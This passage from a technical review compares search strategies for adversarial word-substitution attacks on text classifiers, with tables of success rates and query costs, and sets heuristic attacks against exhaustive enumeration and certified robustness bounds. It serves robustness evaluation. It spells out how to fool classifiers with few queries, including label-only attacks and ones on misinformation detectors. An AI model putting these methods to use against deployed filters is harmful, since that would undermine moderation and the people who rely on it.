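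Many attacks forbid changing the same word twice. When the original text determines the substitutes, this rule removes no texts from the search space, because an attacker can reach any text with *k* changed words by changing each of them once. But it does restrict how a search can move between texts. In the three-word example, A+B+Q is still permitted, but a search that has chosen P can no longer replace it with Q. Without the rule, Yoo and colleagues' version of greedy search would succeed by going from P to A+P, then to A+Q and finally to A+B+Q.

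The rule does shrink the search space when the substitutes depend on the current word, as in Alzantot and colleagues' attack, where successive replacements can take a word through a chain of near-synonyms. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, includes the rule in its settings for that attack, which prevents these chains. The library's "improved" genetic algorithm instead allows up to five replacements of the same word.

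A constraint on the whole text can also prevent a search from reaching a permitted text. If A+B+Q were similar enough to the original but every text with only two of these substitutions failed the similarity test, a search that changes one word at a time could never reach A+B+Q. Lei and colleagues' search could in principle, because it changes up to five words in one step.

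## Which search finds the most adversarial texts for the same number of queries?

The best search depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Among the classic searches, word importance ranking does best when the limit is low, and greedy and beam search overtake it as the limit rises. Particle swarm optimization has the highest success rates on long texts when queries are unlimited, but it needs tens of thousands of them. Bayesian optimization, a newer method, matches or beats word importance ranking and particle swarm with fewer queries, but nobody seems to have tested it against greedy, beam or local search with equal query limits.

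### Comparisons that changed the search space

Early comparisons of searches, such as TextFooler's comparison with the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, often changed the search space as well as the search. Yoo and colleagues describe a worse example, a 2019 paper that claimed Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a kind of guided random search, beat the same genetic attack. Only the genetic attack had to preserve the text's meaning, and Yoo and colleagues couldn't replicate the result.

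Their own figures for BERT on Yelp reviews show how misleading it can be to compare searches that use different substitutes. Substituting words in random order, about the crudest search they tried, succeeded on 53.9% of reviews with WordNet substitutes, using 118 queries on average. Particle swarm with word-vector substitutes succeeded on only 47.2%, using 20,279 queries. These two results alone would suggest that random order is the better search, but when both use the same substitutes, particle swarm's success rate is 17 to 24 percentage points higher.

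When Ren et al. introduced PWWS and Zang et al. introduced particle swarm, both groups kept the search space fixed, but they compared only a few searches.

### Ten searches with unlimited queries

Yoo and colleagues ran ten searches in three search spaces. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 single-sentence film reviews. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 items from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. These five pairs of classifier and dataset, each tested in three search spaces, make 15 settings. No search had a query limit, although the genetic and swarm searches stopped after 20 rounds.

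The table shows six of the searches against BERT on Yelp with word-vector substitutes. The last column covers only the texts that every search flipped.

| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% |
| Unknown-token ranking | 33.2% | 187 | 6.5% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% |
| Beam of width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% |
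| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% |

Greedy search finds more adversarial texts than the genetic algorithm here, with less than a sixth of the queries. Beam search gains 3.2 percentage points over greedy search but uses about seven times as many queries, and particle swarm gains 7.7 points with 25 times as many. Particle swarm also changes about twice as many words as beam search, so limiting edits to, say, 5% of the words could reduce its lead.

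The success rates in all 15 settings were:

| Victim and dataset | Substitutes | Random order | Unknown token | Greedy | Beam of 8 | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | word vectors | 29.9 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 42.7 | 37.6 | 47.2 |
| | HowNet | 72.3 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 89.3 | 96.6 |
| | WordNet | 53.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 74.9 |
| BERT, film reviews | word vectors | 17.6 | 17.8 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
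| | HowNet | 48.8 | 53.6 | 78.6 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| | WordNet | 53.4 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| BERT, SNLI | word vectors | 18.3 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| | HowNet | 82.6 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| | WordNet | 46.2 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 51.9 |
| LSTM, Yelp | word vectors | 47.4 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 51.3 | 54.9 |
| | HowNet | 88.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
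| | WordNet | 74.6 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| LSTM, film reviews | word vectors | 34.4 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| | HowNet | 68.0 | 81.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| | WordNet | 71.8 | 72.0 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.6 |

Particle swarm beats the beam of width eight in ten settings, ties in two and loses in three. Almost all of its advantage is on the long Yelp reviews, where it leads by 2.8 percentage points on average. On the shorter texts it leads by an average of 0.1 points, and one point on the film reviews equals only five texts. These runs used TextAttack's implementation of particle swarm, which may copy words in the wrong direction, so the original algorithm might do better or worse.

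The genetic algorithm is hard to justify. It used more queries than the beam search of width eight in 11 of the 15 settings and had a higher success rate in one. PWWS, the word-ranking method that uses the most queries, is also hard to justify. It used more queries than greedy search in eight settings, and greedy search's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher on average.

### The same searches at equal budgets

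The query counts in these runs are averages over successful attacks only, which can make a better search look less efficient. Suppose search A flips 40 of 100 texts with 200 queries each and fails on the other 60 after 2,000 queries each. Its reported average is 200, although it used 1,280 queries per text overall. Search B flips the same 40 texts with 200 queries each, and also flips ten of the harder ones with 1,500 queries each. B's reported average is 460, more than twice A's, even though B used no more queries than A on any text it flipped.

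A fairer comparison gives every search the same number of queries and counts the adversarial texts each one finds. Yoo and colleagues did this for every limit up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on the datasets of shorter texts. On Yelp and the film reviews, the word-ranking searches lead at first because they start substituting words after a few queries. Greedy and beam search eventually overtake them, while the genetic and swarm searches lag behind.

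Particle swarm has the highest success rate on Yelp when queries are unlimited, but it does poorly when every search gets the same number of queries. Its successful attacks on BERT with word-vector substitutes took more than 20,000 queries on average, so many of them exceeded the largest budget in the comparison.

Which ranking method does best also depends on the budget. At the smallest budgets, random order leads because it uses no queries to rank the words. It soon falls behind as the budget grows, which shows that ranking helps. On SNLI, where the sentences are short, ranking doesn't help enough to justify the queries it uses, and other searches are more efficient.

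Yoo and colleagues recommend word importance ranking when texts are long or time is limited, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. Their results with equal numbers of queries support the recommendation of beam search much more strongly than that of particle swarm.

### Local search and gradient-guided search

Liu and colleagues tested their local search by using it to replace the original search in five existing attacks. They kept each attack's substitutes and constraints, which avoids the main flaw of the early comparisons. The tests covered 26 model-dataset pairs, eight of them in question answering or translation. They attacked every test input of 10 to 100 words that the model handled correctly, and counted an attack as failed if it changed more than a quarter of the words.

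Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of the 26 cases. The table gives five examples, with average queries in brackets.

| Victim and dataset | Original search | Original result | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | particle swarm | 76.4% (2,151) | 76.4% (233) |
| BERT, IMDB | particle swarm | 94.8% (5,375) | 94.2% (4,332) |
| LSTM, IMDB | genetic | 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
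| Convolutional network, IMDB | PWWS | 82.8% (153) | 85.6% (599) |
| BERT, film reviews | TextFooler's ranking | 78.6% (128) | 92.9% (614) |

These runs weren't matched for queries, because each search ran until it succeeded or had no moves left. This hardly matters when comparing local search with the genetic and swarm searches, since local search used fewer queries in all eight cases. Liu and colleagues describe the reduction as an order of magnitude in six of those cases, which is generous because the ratios in those six range from 3.4 to 23.

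The other 18 cases compare local search with searches that go through the words only once. Local search succeeded more often in all of them, but it used more queries, nearly five times as many in the last row of the table. TextFooler's search couldn't have used extra queries, because it stops after one pass. A fair test would stop local search after 128 queries, or let TextFooler's search restart with a different word order until it had used 614.

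Some of the 25 wins are also very small. On SNLI with BERT, local search leads particle swarm by 0.04 percentage points, while particle swarm's results had a standard deviation of 0.20 over ten runs. On SST-2 with BERT, the main results give local search 89.57% and particle swarm 89.40%, but an appendix gives local search 88.90% in the same setting, which would put it behind particle swarm.

That appendix compares local search with plain greedy search in the six particle swarm settings. For BERT on IMDB, local search, which can also undo and exchange substitutions, raised the success rate from 91.2% to 94.2% with 9% more queries. In the other five settings, it added at most 0.7 points. For BERT on SNLI, greedy search reached 75.8% with only 174 queries. Most of local search's query savings over particle swarm therefore come from the greedy search it includes.

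Lei and colleagues measured running time instead of queries. Their gradient-guided search took between a fifth and a third as long as greedy search and succeeded more often on all three datasets. It succeeded on 39.7% of news articles when it could change 5% of the words. Greedy search succeeded on 28.4% even when it could change 20% of the words, and took more than five times as long. A pure gradient method was faster still but succeeded on only 12.8%.

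Running time is a poor measure of the number of queries, because it depends on how many texts the hardware processes at once. Lei and colleagues also tested the searches on only one type of network, and they left dropout on, which probably hurt greedy search most.

### Are the benchmark tasks too easy?

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues can't distinguish good searches from bad ones. They had tried to adapt a successful attack on image classifiers to text. The attack estimates a gradient by comparing the model's output for neighbouring words, then moves to the word that lies in the best direction. It did about as well as existing searches, so they tested how well an attacker could do with almost no search.

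Their simplest baseline goes through the words in random order, picks one random substitute for each, and keeps it if the score improves. A second version continues sampling until the label changes or it reaches a limit, and may replace the same word several times. They ran both against BERT, first with the strict word-vector constraints that Yoo and colleagues had used, and then with no constraints beyond a list of each word's 50 nearest neighbours. On single-sentence film reviews, the results were:

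| Search | Success, constrained | Queries | Success, unconstrained | Queries | Words changed, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one try per word | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Random, repeated tries | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Unknown-token ranking | 17.8% | 30 | 99.6% | 154 | 16.6% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 | 10.5% |

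The constraints leave the searches few substitutes to choose from. A substitute's word vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original, and words in the vocabulary have an average of only 0.72 neighbours that close. Words with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, before the other constraints remove more. A sentence with four replaceable words and three substitutes for each has only 255 altered texts, so an evaluator could try them all. Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict and the victim models too easy to fool for research on search methods to be meaningful.

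The objection is convincing for short texts with word-vector substitutes, where the searches also hardly differ in the table of 15 settings, but it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. With HowNet substitutes on the same film reviews, random order succeeded on 48.8% of texts, greedy search on 78.6% and particle swarm on 82.4%. The differences were also large on Yelp, which Berger and colleagues didn't test.

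Their unconstrained results are also less damaging than they look. Repeated random sampling flipped almost every text with 16 queries, but it changed more than a third of the words, while greedy search changed fewer than a tenth. If attacks could change at most 10% of the words, the two searches would no longer look equal. Without constraints, many of the altered sentences may also have lost their original meaning, in which case a different label isn't an error.

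### Bayesian optimization

Greedy and local search run the victim model on every possible next move. Bayesian optimization instead uses earlier queries to predict which moves are worth trying. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) applied it to text classifiers in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*.

The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested text an expected score and a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that similar texts have similar scores. For two texts *s* and *s′*, the similarity is proportional to

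$$\prod_{i:\, w_i \neq w'_i} e^{-1/\beta_i},$$

where the product runs over the positions at which the texts have different words. Each position has its own β, which the program estimates from the queries so far. If β is 10, changing that word leaves a similarity of 0.90, so the model expects the score to stay about the same. If β is 0.5, the similarity drops to 0.14, which marks the word as important. Unlike a fixed word ranking, these estimates improve as the attack goes on.

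The attack works as follows:

1. Divide the text into blocks of consecutive words, and rank the blocks by how much the score changes when each is deleted.
2. Take the next block, and fit the Gaussian process to texts already tried in that block.
3. Consider the texts that are one substitution away from the best text so far. For each, calculate the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its score would beat the best one, counting any lower score as zero.
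4. Query a batch of texts that have a high expected improvement and differ from one another, then return to step 2 until the block's budget runs out.
5. Move to the next block. After a full pass, rank the blocks again by the estimated importance of their words.
6. Once the label changes, use further queries to look for an adversarial text with fewer changed words.

Step 3 lets the search replace or restore words it has already changed, so its moves are similar to those of local search. In the 20-word example, local search would query all 160 possible moves at every step. Bayesian optimization can instead rank the moves without any queries, then query only the most promising ones.

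Lee and colleagues compared their attack with each existing attack separately, using that attack's own substitutes and query budget. Against BERT, the results included:

| Dataset and substitutes | Existing search | Its success | Its queries | Bayesian success | Bayesian queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, WordNet | PWWS | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
| AG's News, word vectors | TextFooler | 84.7% | 346 | 96.0% | 154 |
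| AG's News, HowNet | particle swarm | 67.2% | 65,860 | 70.8% | 5,176 |
| IMDB, WordNet | PWWS | 97.6% | 1,672 | 99.6% | 449 |
| IMDB, word vectors | TextFooler | 99.1% | 712 | 99.6% | 339 |
| IMDB, HowNet | particle swarm | 100% | 113,343 | 100% | 352 |

These averages include failed attacks, which usually use the most queries, so a search with more successes gets a lower average. To remove this effect, Lee and colleagues also compared queries on the AG's News articles that both their Bayesian optimization attack and PWWS flipped. Bayesian optimization averaged 154 queries and PWWS averaged 311. They also plotted the share of Yelp reviews flipped against the number of queries, and Bayesian optimization needed fewer queries than the existing attacks.

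The computing time needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of texts it uses. The blocks and a limit on the number of earlier texts keep this manageable. On Yelp reviews, the attack still took less running time than PWWS to flip a large transformer's predictions.

This is the best evidence for any search at a few hundred queries, but Lee and colleagues didn't report results for the strongest competitors, which are full greedy search, beam search and local search. The figures from Liu and colleagues don't supply the missing comparison. Their local search took 4,332 queries for BERT on IMDB with HowNet substitutes, compared with 352 for Bayesian optimization, but they attacked only reviews of at most 100 words and allowed at most a quarter of the words to change. Longer reviews offer more words to change and are easier to attack.

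### Comparisons on newer models

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries needed for word importance ranking. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* starts from binary selection, which deletes each half of the text in turn, continues with the half whose deletion lowers the correct label's probability more, and repeats until one word is left. In a 215-word IMDB review, binary selection finds one important word in about 16 queries, while ranking every word takes 215. This advantage disappears if the attack has to find and change many words. The paper's hybrid method deletes larger sections first and switches to deleting single words once a section is short.

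Against Llama 3, a large language model, the results on IMDB were close:

| Way of selecting words | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 98% | 430 |
| Binary | 98% | 547 |
| Hybrid, three sections | 100% | 427 |

The savings were larger for some other models. For GPT-2, the hybrid method cut the average from 593 queries to 475 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. The paper's introduction cites a drop from 484 queries to 362 on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, but the 484 is for binary selection. The standard method, which selects one word at a time, took 425 queries, so the hybrid method saved 15% over it. The averages again count only successful attacks, and the runs had no common limit on queries.

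In two other recent papers, attacks that used more queries succeeded more often. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a genetic search reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, using about 92 queries. Two existing attacks, BAE and A2T, reduced it to 27.6% with 59 queries and to 44.3% with 16, respectively. The genetic search also changed many more words. These results don't contradict the earlier conclusion about genetic algorithms, because the runs used different numbers of queries and the paper compares complete attacks rather than search methods alone. BAE, for example, gets its substitutes from a language model.

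*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for wide beams. With settings that covered more of the search space, the attack fooled more classifiers, including one with adversarial training, but human readers found more incoherent substitutions in the altered texts.

### When the attacker sees only the label

Many commercial systems return a label without probabilities. Almost every substitution leaves the label unchanged, so an attacker can't tell which substitutions bring the text closer to being misclassified. Most label-only attacks therefore substitute words at random until the label changes, then restore or replace words to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. Fixed query budgets are more common in research on label-only attacks.

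*PivotAttack* (2026) allows 100 queries per text, too few to test deleting each word of an average Yelp review once. On SST-2, its attack succeeded on 51.1% of texts against ALBERT, a compact transformer, compared with 47.0% for the best earlier attack, which combines word ranking with beam search. Against a convolutional network on Yelp, it and the best earlier attack both succeeded on 12.9% of texts, but it changed 1.6% of the words instead of 3.0%.

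Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that existing label-only attacks waste queries because they choose substitutions one word at a time and never revise them. Their attack returns to Metropolis–Hastings sampling. After finding a first adversarial text, it repeatedly proposes a random substitution and estimates, without a query, how promising the result is. The estimate combines the text's similarity and fluency with a count of how often changes to that word have produced a wrong label. The attack queries only the proposals it accepts, and it sometimes accepts an unpromising one to escape dead ends. They report better results than earlier attacks when few queries are allowed, on six models including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

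The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Metropolis–Hastings sampling converges when every text has a fixed target value, but here the value depends on which word the search changed last and shifts as the counts grow. The search also covers less than the argument for it implies, because it only substitutes words that the random first step changed and so misses any adversarial text that requires changing another word.

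Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) observe in *OASIS* that different searches succeed on different texts, so they run three label-only attacks in sequence under one shared query budget. If one attack fails, the next starts again from the original text. Their pool of seven attacks allows 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 such sequences. They chose one with a genetic algorithm, using 100 film reviews and BERT, and then tested it on other datasets and models, including the large language model Qwen2.5. They report that it consistently beat each of the attacks run alone.

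Pairing a strong attack with a weaker one may flip more texts than pairing it with another strong one. Suppose attack A flips 50 of 100 texts, attack B flips 45 and attack C flips 30. If B flips only two of the texts that A misses and C flips 15 of them, then A and B together flip 52 texts, while A and C flip 65. Chen and colleagues found that strong attacks tended to flip the same texts, while weaker ones could flip some of the remaining texts.

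### Choosing a search today

The robustness figures from 2020 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe BERT and LSTMs. Even Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o are well behind today's best models. The ranking of the searches may stay valid longer, because much of it follows from how their query counts grow with the length of the text. But no comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to test greedy, beam, local, swarm and Bayesian search together on a newer model with the same substitutes and query budget.

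For an evaluator who can see the classifier's probabilities, Bayesian optimization is the best-supported choice at a few hundred queries per text. Word importance ranking is simpler and needs only slightly more queries. With thousands of queries per text, local search is better than genetic or swarm searches, and beam search is a reasonable alternative on short texts. Particle swarm makes sense only for long texts when the number of queries hardly matters. For label-only attacks, a sequence of different searches is best supported, although each recent paper mainly compares its own method with older ones.

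An evaluator can also run several searches and count a text as vulnerable if any of them changes the classifier's prediction. How much this adds depends on the searches. In Lee and colleagues' test on 500 AG's News articles, Bayesian optimization succeeded against BERT on 363 articles and PWWS on 267. Bayesian optimization also succeeded on 262 of those 267, so adding PWWS would have found only five more.

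## How far do heuristic searches fall short of the true worst case?

On short texts with few synonyms, a heuristic attack can come close to the worst case. In the one comparison below that covers word substitutions alone, accuracy under the attack was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points higher than worst-case accuracy. When the attacker could also make typos, or delete and duplicate words, the gap was often more than 10 points and once reached 49. Most of these figures come from HotFlip, the gradient-guided attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, which runs the victim model on few texts. Greedy, beam and local search run it on far more texts and may come closer to the worst case, but nobody seems to have compared them with full enumeration of word substitutions on a whole test set.

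### Two bounds on exhaustive accuracy

For one model, one test set and one search space,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{exhaustive accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Accuracy under attack minus exhaustive accuracy gives the search gap, the share of inputs that are vulnerable but that the attack failed to break. Exhaustive accuracy minus certified accuracy gives the proof gap, the share of inputs that are safe but that the proof method failed to certify.

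The ordering holds only if all three figures are computed over the same search space. An attack with a longer list of synonyms than the certificate allows can lower accuracy below the certified figure without contradicting the proof.

The search gap can also be small when the search is poor. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 texts correctly, an attack leaves 76 correct, and enumeration leaves 72. The gap is four points, but the attack missed half of the eight vulnerable texts.

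### Trying every synonym and every typo

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, ran HotFlip against small convolutional networks and then tried every permitted text. On SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms or introduce up to three typos. On AG's News, the attacker could introduce up to two typos. Each typo replaced a character with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard.

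Their example is the sentence "you 've seen them a million times", which has 26 letters. Each has one possible typo, so there are 26 texts with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. The largest search spaces in the test sets, counting the original text, were:

| Edits allowed | SST, synonyms | SST, typos | AG's News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 206 | 722 |
| 2 | 674 | 21,116 | 260,282 |
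| 3 | 5,136 | 1,436,026 | not enumerated |

The next table gives results for four ways of training the network. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of vulnerable texts that HotFlip found.

| Setting | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive | Vulnerable texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 synonyms | ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
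| | with random variants | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 92% |
| | with HotFlip's texts | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79% |
| | with interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 87% |
| SST, 3 typos | ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
| | with random variants | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 64% |
| | with HotFlip's texts | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 8% |
| | with interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 100% |
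| AG's News, 2 typos | ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 58% |
| | with random variants | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 66% |
| | with HotFlip's texts | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 56% |
| | with interval bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 100% |

HotFlip did worst against the SST network trained on texts HotFlip had generated, where it found only 8% of the inputs that three typos could flip. Under HotFlip, this network looks slightly more robust than the one trained with interval bounds, with 74.9% accuracy against 73.1%. Under enumeration, its accuracy is only 25.8%, while the interval-bound network's is still 73.1%.

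HotFlip can overstate a classifier's robustness by more when the edit budget is larger. As the number of permitted synonyms rose, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off, while enumeration kept finding new texts that changed the label. Enumeration became too slow at four typos or six synonyms on SST.

Huang and colleagues give four examples of attacks that enumeration found and HotFlip missed. Each needed only one edit: "provides" to "gives", "loudly" to "aloud", "seen" to "sern", and "your" to "tour". HotFlip missed them because its gradient estimate was wrong. Full greedy search tests every possible single edit in its first round, so it would have found all four, using at most 48 queries for a synonym and 205 for a typo. The examples don't show how many of HotFlip's other misses also needed only one edit.

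### Deleting and duplicating words

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, enumerated search spaces that combine several kinds of change. For a convolutional network that reads SST-2 sentences word by word, they used three:

- deleting a stop word, from the list "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of"
- duplicating any word
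- replacing a word with its closest synonym in a paraphrase database

The attacker could make each permitted kind of change up to twice. Only the last is a word substitution, so these results cover a wider problem. Each cell gives accuracy under HotFlip, then exhaustive accuracy, in per cent:

| Training | Delete, replace | Duplicate, replace | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 / 64.4 | 55.8 / 47.9 | 54.8 / 42.4 |
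| With random variants | 70.0 / 66.0 | 54.2 / 49.7 | 56.1 / 46.2 |
| With HotFlip's texts | 74.4 / 68.3 | 68.7 / 56.0 | 69.0 / 51.0 |
| A3T with HotFlip | 73.5 / 70.2 | 69.7 / 57.7 | 68.1 / 55.1 |
| A3T with enumeration | 74.4 / 71.2 | 70.7 / 62.7 | 69.8 / 59.8 |

A3T is their own training method, which handles synonyms with interval bounds and searches for the worst deletions and duplications. In the version that searches with HotFlip, the search gap is 3.3 points for deletions and synonyms, 12.0 for duplications and synonyms, and 13.0 for all three. The gap is therefore much larger when duplication is allowed. One likely reason is that the attacker can duplicate any word but delete only five different ones. Duplicating a word also shifts every later word by one position, and the effect of that shift may be hard to predict from a gradient at the original text.

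They also tested two kinds of typo. On AG's News, with up to two typos of each kind near the start of the article, the search gap ranged from 0 to 20.1 points. On SST-2, with one typo of each kind anywhere in the sentence, it ranged from 8.4 to 37.0 points. The largest gap was again for a network trained on HotFlip's texts, whose accuracy was 70.4% under HotFlip and 33.4% under enumeration.

### An exact worst case for BERT

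Checking every altered text takes little compute if many of them turn into the same input before they reach the model. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses this to compute the exact worst case for BERT when every word may contain a typo. The paper allows one inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped character per word, and the first and last characters must stay the same. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions, and SST-2 sentences have an average of 10⁹⁷.

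The method has three steps:

1. Sort 100,000 common words into groups, mostly keeping words that share a possible typo together.
2. Replace every word in the input with the most frequent word of its group. Treat an unknown string as a typo of the most frequent word that could have produced it.
3. To evaluate an input, list every sequence of group words that its typos can lead to, and run BERT on each one.

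For 66% of SST-2 sentences, all possible typos lead to the same sequence, so a single query is enough to find the worst case. Only 0.009% of test inputs had more than 10,000 possible sequences, and Jones and colleagues counted those inputs as successful attacks.

They also attacked the same models with a beam search of width five. Averaged over six language tasks, the results were:

| Grouping of words | Ordinary accuracy | Under beam search | Exact worst case |
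|---|---|---|---|
| All words linked by shared typos stay together | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Some linked words are separated | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Beam search found 78% of the vulnerable inputs in the first row and 56% in the second, where the search gap is 2.1 points. It tried only a few typos for each word, such as four random ones for the shortest words, so a beam search with all the options might have missed fewer vulnerable inputs. On every task, changing just four words was enough to bring accuracy down to its worst-case value.

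The encoding makes this exactness possible but lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 86.2% for BERT without it. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to synonyms, but when Jia and colleagues linked near-synonyms in the same way, "good" and "terrible" ended up in one group. Splitting such groups would preserve more meaning but increase the number of sequences to test.

Even researchers on this subject can confuse accuracy under attack with guaranteed accuracy. Jones and colleagues compare their worst-case result on SST-2, 80.7%, with a guaranteed 74.9% that they attribute to Huang and colleagues. But 74.9% matches the accuracy under HotFlip of the network that had only 25.8% accuracy under exhaustive search. The network trained with interval bounds had 73.1% accuracy under exhaustive search, so the comparison still favours Jones and colleagues' encodings.

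### Proofs from intervals

For most texts, enumeration is out of reach and an evaluator needs a proof that covers all permitted texts at once. Interval bound propagation does this by tracking a range for every number in the network instead of a single value. As Jia and colleagues apply it to text, it works as follows:

1. For each word, collect the vectors of the original and all its substitutes. In every coordinate, record the lowest and highest value. The resulting ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
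2. Pass the ranges through each layer. For the upper end of a weighted sum, multiply positive weights by the upper ends of the inputs and negative weights by the lower ends. Do the reverse for the lower end.
3. For a function that never falls as its input rises, such as ReLU, apply it to both ends. For a product of two numbers, as in the gates of an LSTM, calculate all four products of the ends and keep the lowest and the highest.
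4. At the output, compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, no permitted text can change the prediction.

If the correct label doesn't win in step 4, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges include combinations of values that no text produces. Suppose only word 3 can change in the three-word example. In terms of the features *a*, *b* and *c*, the original word has the vector (0, 0, 0), P has (1, 1, 0) and Q has (0, 0, 1). The smallest box around these vectors runs from 0 to 1 in every coordinate, so it also contains (1, 1, 1), as if the attacker could use P and Q together. The upper bound on the score is therefore 3.5. The label changes only above 3, so the method can't certify the input, even though it is safe because no real text scores higher than 2.

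The boxes also allow every word to change at once, whatever the edit budget. Huang and colleagues therefore start from the texts with a single edit. They multiply each one's difference from the original by *m* and form the smallest convex region that contains the original and all these stretched points. This region includes every text with up to *m* edits. They pass each stretched point through the first layer, take the lowest and highest values there, and continue with ordinary intervals. The resulting upper bound is often still loose. In the full three-word example with *m* = 2, it is 3.5, while the best permitted text scores 2.5.

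Deletions and duplications change the length of the text, which a fixed list of boxes can't represent. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, solve this for networks that read a text word by word. Their program, ARC, computes the network's state after a shared beginning once and reuses it for every text that begins that way. When different edits lead to the same point in the text, ARC merges the ranges of the resulting states into one. The number of steps then grows linearly with the length of the text, but the merging loses precision. For example, ranges of 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 become 1 to 12, which includes values such as 5 that no text produces.

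Certificates are rarely useful unless training keeps the ranges narrow. Jia and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. This reduced their convolutional network's ordinary accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. Checking 1,000 reviews then took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

### Attack and certificate as a bracket

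An attack and a certificate together confine exhaustive accuracy to a range, even when nobody can compute it. Jia and colleagues did this for IMDB reviews, whose median of 10³¹ permitted versions rules out enumeration. They used a genetic attack with 60 texts per generation and 40 generations. Each cell gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent:

| Training | Bag of words | Convolutional network | LSTM |
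|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 – 9.6 | 0.1 – 7.9 | 0.0 – 6.9 |
| With random variants | 3.5 – 34.6 | 0.3 – 35.2 | 0.0 – 33.0 |
| With interval bounds | 68.9 – 70.5 | 74.2 – 75.0 | 63.0 – 64.7 |

For the convolutional network trained with interval bounds, exhaustive accuracy is known to within a 0.8-point range, so the genetic attack missed at most eight vulnerable reviews out of 1,000, even though it tested a tiny share of the possible texts. For the same type of network trained with random variants, exhaustive accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The narrow ranges show that heuristic search works well on networks with interval training, but this doesn't carry over to ordinary networks. In the typo experiments of Huang and colleagues, HotFlip also found every vulnerable text for the networks trained with interval bounds but missed many for the others.

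A wide bracket can come from a weak search, a loose proof, or both. Zhang and colleagues' LSTM experiments make it possible to tell these apart because they also include enumeration. The table shows some of their results on SST-2 sentences, with up to two changes of each kind. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions.

| Network and training | Changes | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive | Certified | Search gap | Proof gap |
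|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | delete, replace | 71.9% | 68.9% | 4.6% | 3.0 | 64.3 |
| LSTM, ordinary | duplicate, replace | 64.0% | 55.1% | 0.5% | 8.9 | 54.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, with HotFlip's texts | delete, duplicate | 79.1% | 55.7% | 0.0% | 23.4 | 55.7 |
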